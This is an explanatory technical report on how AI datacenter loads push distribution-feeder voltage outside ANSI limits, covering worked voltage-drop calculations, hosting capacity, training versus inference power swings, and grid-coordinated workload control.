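# AI datacenters and grid voltage: how the load causes violations, and whether to coordinate it with grid operators

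## Distribution feeders, voltage limits and where AI datacenters connect

An AI datacenter is a building or campus full of servers that train artificial-intelligence models or run them for users. To the electricity grid it is one customer, but a one-gigawatt (GW) site draws about 1.7 times the average power of San Francisco, and the draw can change within seconds. These changes alter the voltage on nearby lines, which utilities must hold within a narrow band so that everyone's equipment works. Utilities have long controlled voltage with their own hardware. Chung, Liang and colleagues (2026) use *OpenG2G*, a simulator of datacenters and grids, to study what they call runtime coordination, in which the datacenter raises or lowers its own computing in response to grid conditions, within milliseconds to minutes. Whether this is worth doing depends a good deal on where the datacenter connects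 to the grid.

### From the power plant to the customer

Power plants feed the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity over long distances. High voltage reduces losses because the same power needs less current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. Transmission lines end at substations, where large transformers step the voltage down and switchgear isolates faults. Several distribution feeders leave each substation and branch out along streets and roads. These medium-voltage lines commonly operate between about 12 and 35 kilovolts (kV) in the United States. Small transformers on poles or concrete pads then lower the voltage to the 120 volts of an American wall socket. A factory or a datacenter may take medium voltage directly and own its transformers.

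A bus is any junction where lines, transformers or customers connect. Customers along one feeder share its wires, so a heavy load at one point lowers the voltage for its neighbours as well as for itself. Customers on different feeders from one substation share only the substation's bus. In EC&M's *Addressing Power Quality Challenges in AI Data Centers*, the engineering adviser Roosevelt Standifer writes that most industrial customers get their power from distribution substations, often from the same bus as ordinary commercial customers, while a few of the largest connect directly to transmission. Feeders are also the more exposed part of the system, because many miles of their lines run through populated areas and under trees.

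### Voltage, active power and reactive power

Because the grid uses many voltage levels, engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, in per unit (pu). A voltage of 0.95 pu is 5% below nominal, which is 11.85 kV on a 12.47 kV feeder and 114 volts at a 120-volt socket.

Power also comes in two kinds, active and reactive. In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current reverse direction many times a second. The part of the current in step with the voltage delivers active power, which does work such as turning motors, heating rooms and running chips. At this scale it is measured in megawatts (MW). Motors, transformers and lines also need magnetic fields, and the energy in those fields flows in and out every cycle with no net delivery. This flow is reactive power, measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar). It does no work, but it strongly affects voltage, and the current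 that carries it uses some of the wires' capacity.

Active power P and reactive power Q combine at right angles, so the apparent power is S = √(P² + Q²), in megavolt-amperes (MVA). S determines how much current the line must carry, and the power factor is P/S. A 10 MW load with a power factor of 0.95 also needs about 3.3 Mvar, so it draws 10.5 MVA, or about 487 amperes on a 12.47 kV feeder. At a power factor of 1, the same load would need 463 amperes. Server power supplies contain circuits that correct the power factor, and Standifer puts it close to 1 for computing equipment. A datacenter therefore affects feeder voltage mainly through its active power, with some reactive power from transformers and cooling.

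Utilities control feeder voltage with a few standard devices. A voltage regulator is a transformer with a movable connection, the tap, that raises or lowers the voltage in small steps. A typical American regulator has 32 steps of 0.625% each, for a range of 10% up or down. Many substation transformers have a tap changer that does the same for all their feeders at once. A capacitor bank raises the voltage by supplying reactive power close to where customers need it, so that less has to travel down the line. Tap changers are mechanical, and utilities typically set them to wait tens of seconds before they move.

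### What the voltage limits require

In the United States, the national standard ANSI C84.1 sets two ranges for the voltage at the point where the utility delivers power to the customer. Range A is the normal range, and utilities should design and run their systems so that voltage seldom leaves it. Range B is wider and allows for conditions that arise in practice, including emergencies. Under the standard, excursions into Range B should be limited in extent, frequency and duration, and the utility should correct them within a reasonable time.

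| Supply to the customer | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 volts nominal | 114–126 V (0.95–1.05 pu) | 110–127 V (0.917–1.058 pu) |
| Medium voltage, such as 12.47 kV | 0.975–1.05 pu | 0.95–1.058 pu |

The standard has no legal force until a state utility commission writes it, or a similar voltage band, into its rules.

Simulations commonly count a violation whenever voltage leaves the band from 0.95 to 1.05 pu, as Chung and colleagues do. That band matches Range A for a household, but they apply it to points along the feeder. Voltage usually falls a little further through the last transformer and wires, so the test is somewhat lenient at the low end. The test is stricter than ANSI C84.1 on momentary excursions, such as the dip when a large motor starts. The standard governs sustained voltage and exempts them, whereas a second-by-second simulation counts them all, so a violation in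 a simulation does not necessarily breach the standard.

Induction motors, the usual kind in pumps, fans and compressors, can lose torque or run hotter when voltage is outside the limits. Their torque varies with the square of the voltage, so at 0.90 pu a motor has only 81% of its normal starting torque. A running motor under a steady load draws more current when voltage is low. At 0.95 pu, it draws roughly 5% more current and produces roughly 11% more heat in the windings, which shortens the life of the insulation if it continues. Too high a voltage saturates the motor's iron core, which makes the motor draw extra reactive current and run hotter.

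Electronics tolerate a wider band. Under the ITIC curve, a computer industry guideline, equipment should run continuously between 0.90 and 1.10 pu and survive deeper dips if they are short. But power supplies hold their output constant, so they draw more current when voltage falls, which lowers the voltage a little further. High voltage strains surge protectors, capacitors and insulation.

Protective equipment also responds to voltage problems and can turn them into a loss of supply. Relays disconnect motors when voltage is low. Rooftop solar inverters switch off after some seconds above about 1.10 pu. Extra current at low voltage brings fuses and overcurrent relays closer to tripping. Many datacenters switch to backup supplies during a voltage dip. The ability of a load to stay connected, called ride-through, is a separate issue.

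Datacenters have already caused voltage violations. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund, surveyed 25 utilities in mid-2024 for *Utility Experiences and Trends Regarding Data Centers* (2024). Four of the 23 that answered the relevant question had seen voltage violations from existing datacenters, and five had seen overloaded equipment. EPRI did not ask how large or frequent the violations were, and its results do not separate violations on distribution feeders from those on the transmission system.

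### How much electricity datacenters use

Datacenters use a small but fast-growing share of the world's electricity. In an updated projection from April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* has datacenter consumption roughly doubling from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, when it would be about 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that datacenter demand rose 17% that year, while total electricity demand rose 3%. The trade publication Enlit, citing the same IEA work, reported a 50% rise for AI-focused datacenters.

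This affects the United States more than most countries. The IEA expects datacenters to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030. American datacenters used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory's 2024 assessment projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) still relies on those figures. The laboratory's newer estimate is that datacenters will use roughly 11.8% of American electricity by the end of the decade, according to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

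Forecasts in gigawatts run higher and are harder to compare. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reported that the research firm BloombergNEF expects US datacenter demand to reach about 118 GW by 2030. If US datacenters drew that much around the clock, they would use about 1,030 TWh a year, more than the IEA projects for datacenters worldwide. Part of the gap may be the difference between the most that sites could draw and what they draw on average, but the forecasters probably also disagree.

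Utilities' forecasts can also double-count the same project, because developers often ask several utilities for power but build only once. The *National Load Growth Report 2025*, by the American consultancy Grid Strategies, added up the utilities' forecasts and found 166 GW of growth in summer peak demand by 2030, about 90 GW of it from datacenters. The consultancy's market analysis suggested that the datacenter figure was about 25 GW too high.

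### Which datacenters sit on feeders

These totals don't show how many datacenters share a line with homes and shops. Size is the best guide to where a datacenter connects, but published rules of thumb differ. Utility Analytics Institute's *Data Center Demand Forecasting and Capacity Planning* places sites under 20 MW on the distribution system and larger ones on transmission. *Considerations for Distributed Edge Data Centers and Use of Building Loads* (Garg, Booten and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, uses three classes. Sites under 5 MW sit on feeders among other customers, sites of 5 to 100 MW connect at distribution substations, and sites above 100 MW generally connect to transmission. Its example of the smallest class is a 4 MW datacenter in Raleigh, North Carolina, close to homes and commercial buildings.

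Utilities commonly build the main section of a feeder for about 600 amperes. That gives a capacity of about 13 MVA at 12.47 kV and 36 MVA at 34.5 kV, before the utility reserves any for faults or existing customers. A site of a few megawatts fits on many feeders. A 20 MW site would overload a 12.47 kV feeder by itself, though it might fit on a 34.5 kV feeder with few other customers. Several small sites can also overload a feeder together. Garg and colleagues cite utility reports of clusters reaching 30 MW at feeder level, more than the local equipment could carry.

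The word "distribution" can mislead for the middle class of datacenters, from 5 to 100 MW. A 40 MW datacenter may take medium-voltage power through several dedicated feeders, so that it shares the substation bus and transformers with its neighbours but no feeder. Its load swings still affect the neighbours' voltage by moving the voltage at the bus, but less than they would along a shared feeder. A study that places a datacenter halfway along a residential feeder therefore describes a different case.

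*A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest estimate of the national split. It cites a May 2026 assessment by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, the new name of the laboratory where Garg and colleagues worked. According to the assessment, about 9 to 10 GW of the current American project pipeline could feasibly connect at distribution voltage, with requests ranging from 2 MW to more than 100 MW. That is about a tenth of the roughly 90 GW in the utilities' forecasts. The fraction is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two figures cover different sets of projects, and some projects that could connect at distribution voltage may not do so.

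The same assessment estimates that this demand could require 3,000 to 4,000 new feeders and several thousand new substation transformers. That is only 2 to 3 MW per new feeder, far less than a feeder can carry, so the count may include other large loads or duplicate lines for backup. Even so, connecting a tenth of the pipeline would be a lot of work for distribution utilities, and they would have little data to guide them. Dhakal and colleagues note that direct measurements of hyperscale datacenters, the very large ones run by cloud companies, remain scarce at distribution connection points.

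### Small inference sites near substations

One set of plans would deliberately put more AI computing on the distribution system. In February 2026 EPRI announced a collaboration with the chip designer NVIDIA, the warehouse owner Prologis and the datacenter builder InfraPartners. They will study sites of 5 to 20 MW at or near substations with spare capacity, and aim to have at least five pilots in development by the end of 2026. The news aggregator daily.dev, summarizing an *IEEE Spectrum* article, gives a larger number, roughly 25 sites across five American utilities. The sites would handle inference, which means running finished models to answer requests, rather than training new models. Because an operator can send a request to any site that holds the model, it could shift work away from a substation that is short of capacity.

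How far this goes depends partly on how much of AI computing is inference, and sources conflict on that share. Garg and colleagues say about 90% of today's AI workloads are training and expect the ratio to reverse by 2030. Chung and colleagues cite estimates that inference already accounts for 80 to 90% of AI computing demand. Garg and colleagues' figure is hard to rely on because they apply it first to AI workloads and then to growth in power demand.

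A larger share of inference would not by itself move datacenters onto feeders, because distance from users hardly matters for a chatbot. A thousand kilometres of optical fibre adds only about 10 milliseconds to a round trip, while Chung and colleagues set a target of 50 milliseconds for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Distance matters more for machines that must react at once. Available power is a stronger reason to build near substations than the usual argument that users want quick answers. Some substations have power available now, while new transmission lines take years.

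### The largest campuses are not on feeders

The large sites that dominate the forecasts connect to the transmission network rather than to distribution feeders. In EPRI's survey, all the datacenters in service were smaller than 500 MW and most were under 100 MW, but 60% of the utilities had requests for 500 MW or more, and 48% had requests for at least 1,000 MW. In *MegaWatt Mayhem*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues (2025) cite a 1.2 GW project in Abilene, Texas, and write that a single campus can require its own substations and high-voltage lines. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a site below 100 MW can manage with one utility substation, while a larger campus needs several, or extensions to the transmission network. According to a memo on the website of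 the developer CloudHQ, datacenters now in development almost always need a connection at transmission voltage.

Findings from feeders do not automatically apply to these campuses, partly because active power has less effect on voltage on high-voltage lines. A feeder's wires have enough resistance for active power to change the voltage substantially, so a datacenter can directly affect voltage by cutting its computing. On high-voltage lines, resistance is small compared with reactance, the opposition to current that comes from magnetic fields, and voltage responds mainly to reactive power. The same percentage cut in computing therefore corrects voltage less effectively, although it may still relieve an overloaded line or a shortage of generation.

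Utilities also use different equipment for large campuses. Where studies find too little voltage support, they install devices such as static synchronous compensators, which use power electronics to supply or absorb reactive power within a fraction of a second. These are a much faster alternative to workload control than mechanical tap changers are. A campus behind its own substation has no houses along its line, and its disturbances spread through the transmission grid instead. Mughees and colleagues recount that in July 2024, a fault on one 230 kV line in Northern Virginia led datacenters at 25 to 30 substations to drop about 1,500 MW of load, more than a hundred times what a 12.47 kV feeder can carry.

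In their research on runtime coordination, Chung and colleagues begin by describing datacenters that draw tens of megawatts and planned ones that would draw gigawatts. But their default grid model is a distribution feeder, and they compare their controllers on three standard test feeders. Their results apply most directly to small sites that share a line with other customers, which account for a minority of the capacity that developers plan to build.

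## How a datacenter pushes feeder voltage too low or too high

Voltage drops along a wire as current flows through it, so a large load near the end of a feeder lowers the voltage there and for the customers along the way. When the load disappears, the voltage comes back up. Utilities compensate for the drop by boosting the voltage at the start of the feeder. The voltage can fall too low if the datacenter draws more than the boost allows for, and rise too high if it draws less.

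### The voltage drop along one line

Consider a single line from a substation to a datacenter, with resistance R and reactance X, which together make up its impedance. If the datacenter draws active power P and reactive power Q at line voltage V, the fraction of the voltage lost on the way is roughly

ΔV/V ≈ (R·P + X·Q) / V²

This follows from Ohm's law, under which the voltage drop equals current times impedance. The part of the current in step with the voltage is proportional to P/V, and the part that lags by a quarter of a cycle is proportional to Q/V. The in-step current causes a drop of R·P/V across the resistance. The lagging current causes a drop of X·Q/V across the reactance, which shifts the timing forward by a quarter of a cycle, so this drop is also in step with the voltage. The two drops therefore add, and dividing their sum by V gives the fractional drop. V is squared because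 a higher voltage needs less current for the same power and also makes each lost volt a smaller fraction of the total.

The current also produces two other terms, X·P/V and R·Q/V, at right angles to the voltage. They shift the voltage's timing but hardly change its size. *Critical behaviour in charging of electric vehicles* (2015), a study of cars charging on a shared network, derives the drop in the same way and neglects these terms because the timing shift between the two ends of a distribution line is small. On a three-phase line, V is the voltage between two wires and P and Q are totals for all three phases, so the factors of three cancel.

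### A 5 MW datacenter on a 12.47 kV line

Suppose the line has R = 0.92 ohm and X = 1.9 ohm, about what three miles of a common overhead conductor would have. The datacenter draws 5 MW at a power factor of 0.95. That is at the low end of the range that Mao, Mathieu and Dvorkin (2026), in *Online Feedback Optimization of Energy Storage to Smooth Data Center Grid Impacts*, give for datacenters, 95% and above. At that power factor, the site also needs 1.64 Mvar of reactive power. With power in megawatts and voltage in kilovolts, the units work out directly:

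- R·P = 0.92 × 5 = 4.60
- X·Q = 1.9 × 1.64 = 3.12
- V² = 12.47² = 155.5
- ΔV/V ≈ (4.60 + 3.12) / 155.5 = 0.050

The voltage drop is about 5%, with 3 percentage points from active power and 2 from reactive power. If the power factor were 1, the drop would be about 3%. At a fixed power factor, reactive power is proportional to active power, so each megawatt the datacenter adds or sheds changes its voltage by about 1%.

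Other customers use the line as well. Suppose the substation holds 1.00 pu and the other customers cause a further 2% drop. A voltage regulator at the start of the line can add 5% with eight of its 0.625% steps. To first order, the percentages simply add:

| Situation | Regulator | Other customers | Datacenter | Voltage at the datacenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter not yet running | 0 | −2% | 0 | 0.98 pu |
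| Datacenter draws 5 MW | 0 | −2% | −5% | 0.93 pu |
| Regulator moves up eight steps | +5% | −2% | −5% | 0.98 pu |
| Datacenter drops off | +5% | −2% | 0 | 1.03 pu |
| Datacenter drops off on a sunny day with light local load | +5% | +2% | 0 | 1.07 pu |

The regulator corrects the feeder's undervoltage of 0.93 pu, but customers just after the regulator now receive 1.05 pu, the top of the permitted band. A ninth regulator step would push their voltage above the limit.

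The datacenter may then drop off, for example because its protection switches it to backup supply. The regulator waits tens of seconds before it starts to step down, so the line keeps a boost meant for a 5 MW load that is no longer there. With ordinary local demand, the voltage is then 1.03 pu, which is harmless. On a sunny day, solar panels along the line may export more power than the neighbours use. The 2% voltage drop from local demand then becomes a 2% rise, and the voltage reaches 1.07 pu.

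That is above even the 1.058 pu ceiling of Range B, although the regulator should correct it within minutes. Before the datacenter dropped off, with the sun out, the voltage at the site would have been 1.02 pu, which is inside the band. The example assumes that the regulator was still eight steps up when the datacenter dropped off. A regulator that closely follows the voltage at the far end of the line would already have moved down a few steps, so the peak would be lower. But fluctuating solar output can change a feeder's voltage faster than the regulating equipment responds, according to EPRI Journal (2015).

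### Why cutting power can make things worse

In the undervoltage case, the datacenter can help by computing less. Cutting its load by 2 MW raises its voltage by about 2%, from 0.93 to 0.95 pu, which ends the violation.

On the sunny day, shedding load does harm because the datacenter's draw is holding the voltage down, at 1.02 pu. Shedding 2 MW raises it to 1.04 pu, shedding 3 MW raises it to the upper limit, and shedding everything raises it to 1.07 pu. The site therefore has to keep drawing at least 2 MW until the regulator steps down. If the voltage were already too high, more computing would help lower it.

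*GPU-to-Grid* (Liang, Chung and colleagues, 2026) argues that drawing less power is not always better for the grid, contrary to common belief. This is the central point of its proposal to control feeder voltage through the power use of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Drawing less is reasonable when the grid is short of generation, but local voltage can be either too low or too high. A controller therefore needs a voltage measurement from the feeder, because a general signal that the grid is under stress does not indicate whether to raise or lower power use.

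A datacenter can't correct the overvoltage that its own disconnection causes, because once it is on backup supply, changes to its computing no longer affect the feeder. Workload control can help with overvoltage from solar power or a neighbour's disconnection if the site is still connected and has spare capacity and work to run.

Under normal conditions, load lowers voltage and export raises it, but the effect of export can in principle reverse. *An Exact Componentwise Voltage-Monotonicity Threshold for Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) derives the point beyond which exporting more power from the end of a line stops raising the voltage there. The right-angle terms neglected above grow with the power flow and eventually outweigh the rise. On the example line, with no reactive power flowing, that threshold is roughly 40 MW, about three times what a 12.47 kV feeder can carry.

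### From one line to a branching feeder

Real feeders have dozens or hundreds of connection points. Engineers extend the formula to all of them with a linear model called LinDistFlow, short for linearized distribution flow. With quantities in per unit, it reads

v = v₀ − **R**p − **X**q

Here v lists the voltage at every bus, v₀ is the substation voltage, and p and q list the active and reactive power that customers draw at each bus. **R** and **X** are tables with one row and one column per bus. *Signal-Anticipation in Local Voltage Control in Distribution Systems* (2018) uses separate terms with opposite signs for generation and consumption, so solar output adds to the voltage and load subtracts from it.

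*Distribution System Voltage Control under Uncertainties using Tractable Chance Constraints* (2017) gives the physical meaning of each entry in the tables. A load at bus k affects the voltage at bus i only through the line sections that are on both buses' paths from the substation. The resistance entry for the two buses is the total resistance of those shared sections, and the reactance entry is their total reactance.

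In the worked example, a house halfway along the line shares half the impedance with the datacenter, so the datacenter lowers the house's voltage by 2.5%. A house beyond the datacenter loses the full 5%. A house on a side street that branches off at the halfway point loses 2.5%, however long the side street is. The model predicts no effect on a neighbouring feeder because it treats the substation voltage as fixed and ignores the small change at the shared bus.

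The linear model leaves out the power that the line itself consumes. The full equations in *Statistics of voltage drop in radial distribution circuits* (2010) include it. On the example line, these losses are about 0.18 MW and 0.38 Mvar, and including them raises the datacenter's calculated voltage drop from 5.0% to 5.4%. The model also treats squared voltage as a linear function of voltage. According to *Pseudo-gradient Based Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (2015), the resulting error is at most 0.25% when the voltage is 5% from nominal and 1% when it is 10% away.

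These errors are small, but the allowed voltage band is narrow, so a bus that the linear model places at 0.952 pu may actually be in violation. The model is therefore better for estimating the direction and rough size of voltage changes than for counting violations. In *Voltage Regulation in Distribution Systems with Data Center Loads*, Chen and Zhang (2025) designed their datacenter controller with LinDistFlow and tested it with the nonlinear equations. They report that the choice of model made no qualitative difference to their results.

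### What makes violations more likely

Distance from the substation matters most in the formula, since every extra mile adds resistance and reactance. On the example line, the 5 MW datacenter lowers the voltage by about 1.7% per mile. Close to the substation, the wires reach their current limit before the voltage falls too far, but further out the voltage falls too far first. The switch happens a little over a mile out on this line, assuming the substation is at 1.00 pu with no boost and no other customers. Fang and Li (2026), in *Hosting Capacity Assessment and Enhancement for Edge Data Centers*, found the same pattern in a numerical study of small datacenters on distribution networks, where current set the limit at some buses, voltage at others, and both at the rest. Chen and Zhang write that large datacenters often sit at the ends of lines, where voltage is hardest to hold.

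Lines of the same length can also differ greatly in strength. Halving a wire's diameter quadruples its resistance but raises its reactance only slightly. The voltage class has an even larger effect, because V is squared. With the same impedance at 34.5 kV, the datacenter would cause a drop of about 0.65% instead of 5%.

On the example line, active power causes more of the voltage drop than reactive power because the datacenter draws three times as much of it. One Mvar moves the voltage about twice as much as one MW, since the line's reactance is 2.1 times its resistance. Papers on this subject often explain the importance of active power by the high resistance of distribution lines relative to their reactance. This can mislead, because the resistance is high compared with transmission but often still lower than the reactance. *Analyzing Cross-Phase Effects of Reactive Power Intervention on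 Distribution Voltage Control* (2023) gives a ratio of reactance to resistance between 2 and 4 on many distribution systems, against more than 10 on transmission. If the example line had the same total impedance but a ratio of 10, the active-power part of the drop would shrink from 3 points to 0.7.

When load is uneven across a feeder's three phases, the average voltage understates the worst violation. Each phase has its own voltage, and most houses connect to just one phase. Suppose the 2% drop from other customers is an average of 4% on one phase and 1% on each of the others. With the datacenter running and no boost, the phases are at about 0.91, 0.94 and 0.94 pu. The datacenter would have to shed 4 MW to bring the lowest phase back to 0.95 pu, twice as much as in the balanced case. If one phase is too low while another, with more solar panels, is too high, changing all three equally can't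 fix both. This arithmetic treats the phases as independent, but current in one wire also induces voltage in the others, so analyzing a real feeder requires a three-phase model.

Solar output raises feeder voltage, unlike load, and often peaks when people are out and residential demand is low. On the example line, each megawatt exported near the far end raises the voltage there by about 0.6%. If the voltage drop caused by other customers shrinks to 0.5% at midday, a little over 4 MW of solar would turn it into the 2% rise used above. Dhakal and colleagues add that a datacenter may absorb local solar power in some hours and worsen the feeder's peak in others. They recommend planning the load, solar output, storage and voltage control together. Comparing annual totals would miss the hours when the datacenter worsens the peak.

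Capacitor banks can leave unwanted boost on a feeder just as regulators can. A 1.2 Mvar bank next to the datacenter raises the voltage by about 1.5% whenever it is on, whether or not the datacenter is running. If the bank is already on, the regulator needs only six steps instead of eight to bring the site back to 0.98 pu. When the datacenter drops off, the voltage still rises to about 1.03 pu, because the total boost is the same. But a bank's boost is harder to remove. The bank switches on or off as a whole, some banks have no automatic switch, and others follow a clock or the outdoor temperature, so a bank can stay on through a night of light load when the boost isn't needed.

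When several datacenters share a feeder, their effects on voltage add up because they draw power through the same wires. A second 5 MW site halfway along the example line would lower the voltage at the first site by another 2.5%, deepening the undervoltage there from 0.93 to about 0.905 pu. The combined load would also be close to the limit of the wires. In Chen and Zhang's simulations, the average voltage deviation tended to rise as the number of datacenters increased from one to five.

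Ordinary power swings at separate sites partly cancel if they happen at different moments, but not if a common trigger makes them happen together. For example, a voltage dip can make several sites disconnect at once. Dhakal and colleagues warn that sites under one operator could also disconnect or return together because they share scheduling, firmware or protection settings, though they call this a plausible risk rather than something observed everywhere.

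### Hosting capacity and the shortage of measurements

Utilities judge whether a feeder can take a new connection by its hosting capacity, the most load or generation that a given point can accept before voltage, current or protection goes outside its limits. Most experience with these assessments comes from solar power. By 2015, EPRI and utility engineers had analyzed 35 feeders in detail with simulation software. Reno and Broderick, at Sandia National Laboratories, analyzed 216 medium-voltage feeders and examined how hosting capacity varied along each one.

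The solar work also gives some idea of how uncertain such estimates are. In one example, EPRI simulates many ways of placing solar panels on a feeder and plots the highest voltage for each against the total amount of solar. Every arrangement stays below 1.05 pu up to a certain total. Beyond that total, whether the voltage stays below 1.05 pu depends on where the panels are. EPRI also warns that studies using the same data can get sharply different results depending on how they treat voltage regulators. Their treatment would matter at least as much for a datacenter. In the worked example, the sudden loss of the load takes the feeder to either 1.02 pu or 1.07 pu, depending on the position of the regulator.

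Nothing comparable seems to be public for real feeders with datacenters. Fang and Li's study is numerical, and two other recent studies of datacenter hosting capacity use models of transmission networks. *Impact of Security Modeling Fidelity on Hyperscale Data Center Hosting Capacity Assessment* (2026) uses a 24-bus test system at 138 and 230 kV. It treats the datacenter as a constant load and uses the DC power-flow approximation, which assumes every bus is at nominal voltage, so it cannot detect voltage violations. *Hosting Capacity Assessment of Data Centers with Voltage Ride-Through Capability* (2026) simulates voltage during faults on a 118-bus transmission model.

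Garg and colleagues propose hosting-capacity maps made specifically for datacenters. They describe a hypothetical feeder with 8 MW of spare capacity and a datacenter requesting 15 MW. Efficiency measures and flexible demand in nearby buildings, along with reuse of the datacenter's heat, free another 10 MW. The calculation includes only megawatts, not voltage. On the worked example's line, a 5 MW site three miles out would by itself lower the voltage by the full 5% allowed below nominal, well before the wires reached capacity.

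Simulations of datacenters on feeders have a related weakness, because researchers choose the datacenter's size relative to the feeder. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) uses real power traces from AI training, but scales them until the voltage swings by 4.5% either way, just inside the limit. According to standard data for the study's 33-bus test feeder, this requires the datacenter's power to swing by roughly 2.5 MW in each direction, while all the other customers together draw about 3.7 MW. A site that large is possible, and the study is a fair test of a controller under difficult conditions, but it doesn't show how often those conditions occur.

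There is little field evidence on the voltage level itself. The main source is still EPRI's survey of utilities, which does not give the size of the violations or single out feeders. Other field reports concern power quality, meaning flicker or a distorted voltage waveform. Powerside's *helping a data center and utility work in harmony* reports that lights flickered for customers who shared wires with a datacenter, because distortion from the datacenter's backup power system interacted with a badly sized utility capacitor bank. The utility moved the datacenter to another feeder while both sides worked on a fix. Powerside sells this kind of diagnosis, so it has a commercial interest in the account.

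A much larger data set comes from about 770,000 home sensors run by Whisker Labs. As heise online's *AI energy hunger* reported, more than half of the homes with the strongest waveform distortion in 2024 were within 20 miles of major datacenters. Uptime Institute's *Are data centers to blame for power quality issues?* (2025) objected that this correlation does not prove that datacenters are the cause. The objection seems right for feeder effects, since the area within 20 miles of a datacenter can contain many feeders and other industries. Waveform distortion is also a different quantity from voltage level, and a home can have high distortion while its voltage is exactly 1.00 pu.

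Dhakal and colleagues point out that distribution systems have far more equipment than transmission systems and often less monitoring. Many utility meters record averages over 15 minutes or an hour, so the minute of overvoltage in the worked example might not show up in their data. In an April talk, Powerside (2026) recommended feeder measurement devices with high sampling rates at all new and existing datacenters. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, but without such records there is no good way to learn how often datacenters push feeders out of their voltage band.

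## How fast AI workloads change their power draw

Real AI datacenters draw power less steadily than the one in the worked example, which drew a constant 5 MW until it dropped off. A site that trains a large model can repeatedly halve or double its power draw within a fraction of a second, while the power draw of a site that answers users' requests mostly follows the time of day. Tap changers, and perhaps workload control, can follow slow changes, but fast changes need other remedies.

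### Why training power swings

Training repeats one short routine many thousands of times. Each GPU runs its own share of the data through the model and works out how the model's parameters should change. All the GPUs must then combine their results in an exchange called an all-reduce before any of them can start the next round. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, 2025) reports that a GPU draws close to its rated maximum power while it computes and close to its idle power while it waits for the exchange. It also waits, less often, when the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure.

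Thousands of GPUs wait at the same moment, so their dips in power add up. Engineers can overlap some of the data exchange with computing, but a significant wait usually remains. They could also let the GPUs run out of step, though Choukse and colleagues note that this can make the training less accurate or slower to converge. Small timing differences between racks smooth the sharpest spikes. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) put these differences at milliseconds in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, an account of a Meta datacenter. Differences that short barely change a dip that lasts a second.

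### How large the swings are, and how often they come

The clearest measurement from the grid's side is a year-long record from Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, which showed a load cycling at about 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook the pattern for a stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026). Choukse and colleagues measured a large training job on NVIDIA H100 servers and found most of the variation in power draw between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles lasting from five seconds down to a third of a second.

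Power swings are proportionally smaller for a whole site than for a single GPU, because the site's cooling, storage and network equipment keeps running. The power of a single H100 falls by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply. Bizo (2025), in *Electrical considerations with large AI compute*, estimates that in the worst cases a training system's load doubles within milliseconds. For a rack of 72 GPUs from NVIDIA's newer GB200 generation, he estimates jumps from 60–70 kW to more than 150 kW, above the rack's rated 132 kW. He bases these figures on hardware specifications and information from equipment vendors.

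Most published totals for very large clusters are calculated rather than measured. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers an H100 whose power draw drops from 700 W to 100 W. With a 90% efficient power supply, the draw from the grid falls by 667 W. If 100,000 GPUs do this in step, the total drop is 66.7 MW. This is a high estimate for the GPUs because it assumes that they all fall fully to idle at once.

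*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster variations, of 5 to 30 Hz, within the high-power phase of the main cycle. Server power supplies hold their input current for one or two cycles of the 60 Hz supply, which limits how sharp a change can look from outside. Cheerla and Yogarathnam conclude that a facility needs roughly 50 milliseconds to ramp. They also found that almost all simulation studies of these swings use synthetic load profiles or profiles derived from computing logs, so the timing of the swings is much better established than their size at the grid connection.

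### Why inference is smoother

Requests reach an inference site at different times and take different amounts of work, and the servers never all have to wait for one another, so one server's power draw often rises while another's falls. If the power draws of N servers vary independently, the variation in their total, as a fraction of the average total, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Suppose a 5 MW site has 500 servers of 10 kW each, and each server's power typically varies by 30% around its average. The total then varies by only about 1.3%, or 67 kW. On the example line, that moves the voltage by about 0.04%.

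Averaging across servers does not remove changes that they all share. Mughees and colleagues describe strong daily and weekly patterns in inference, along with surges around events. A large model can also occupy several servers that work in step, but these groups are much smaller than a training cluster. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. Since developers plan to use the small sites near substations for inference, slow changes in load should be the main voltage problem there, though this conclusion would not apply to a feeder site used for training.

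### Four effects on the grid

People often group several electrical problems under "power quality", although they have different causes and remedies.

| Effect | What changes | Time scale | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow voltage drift | The voltage level | Tens of seconds to hours | Tap changers, capacitor banks, possibly workload control |
| Flicker | The voltage level, in rapid repeated steps | About a tenth of a second to several seconds | Smoother load, fast power electronics, stronger lines |
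| Harmonics | The shape of the voltage or current wave | Within each 60 Hz cycle | Filters, better power supplies |
| Oscillations | Power flows and voltage, in a steady rhythm | About 0.1 Hz to over 100 Hz | Smoother load, retuned equipment controls |

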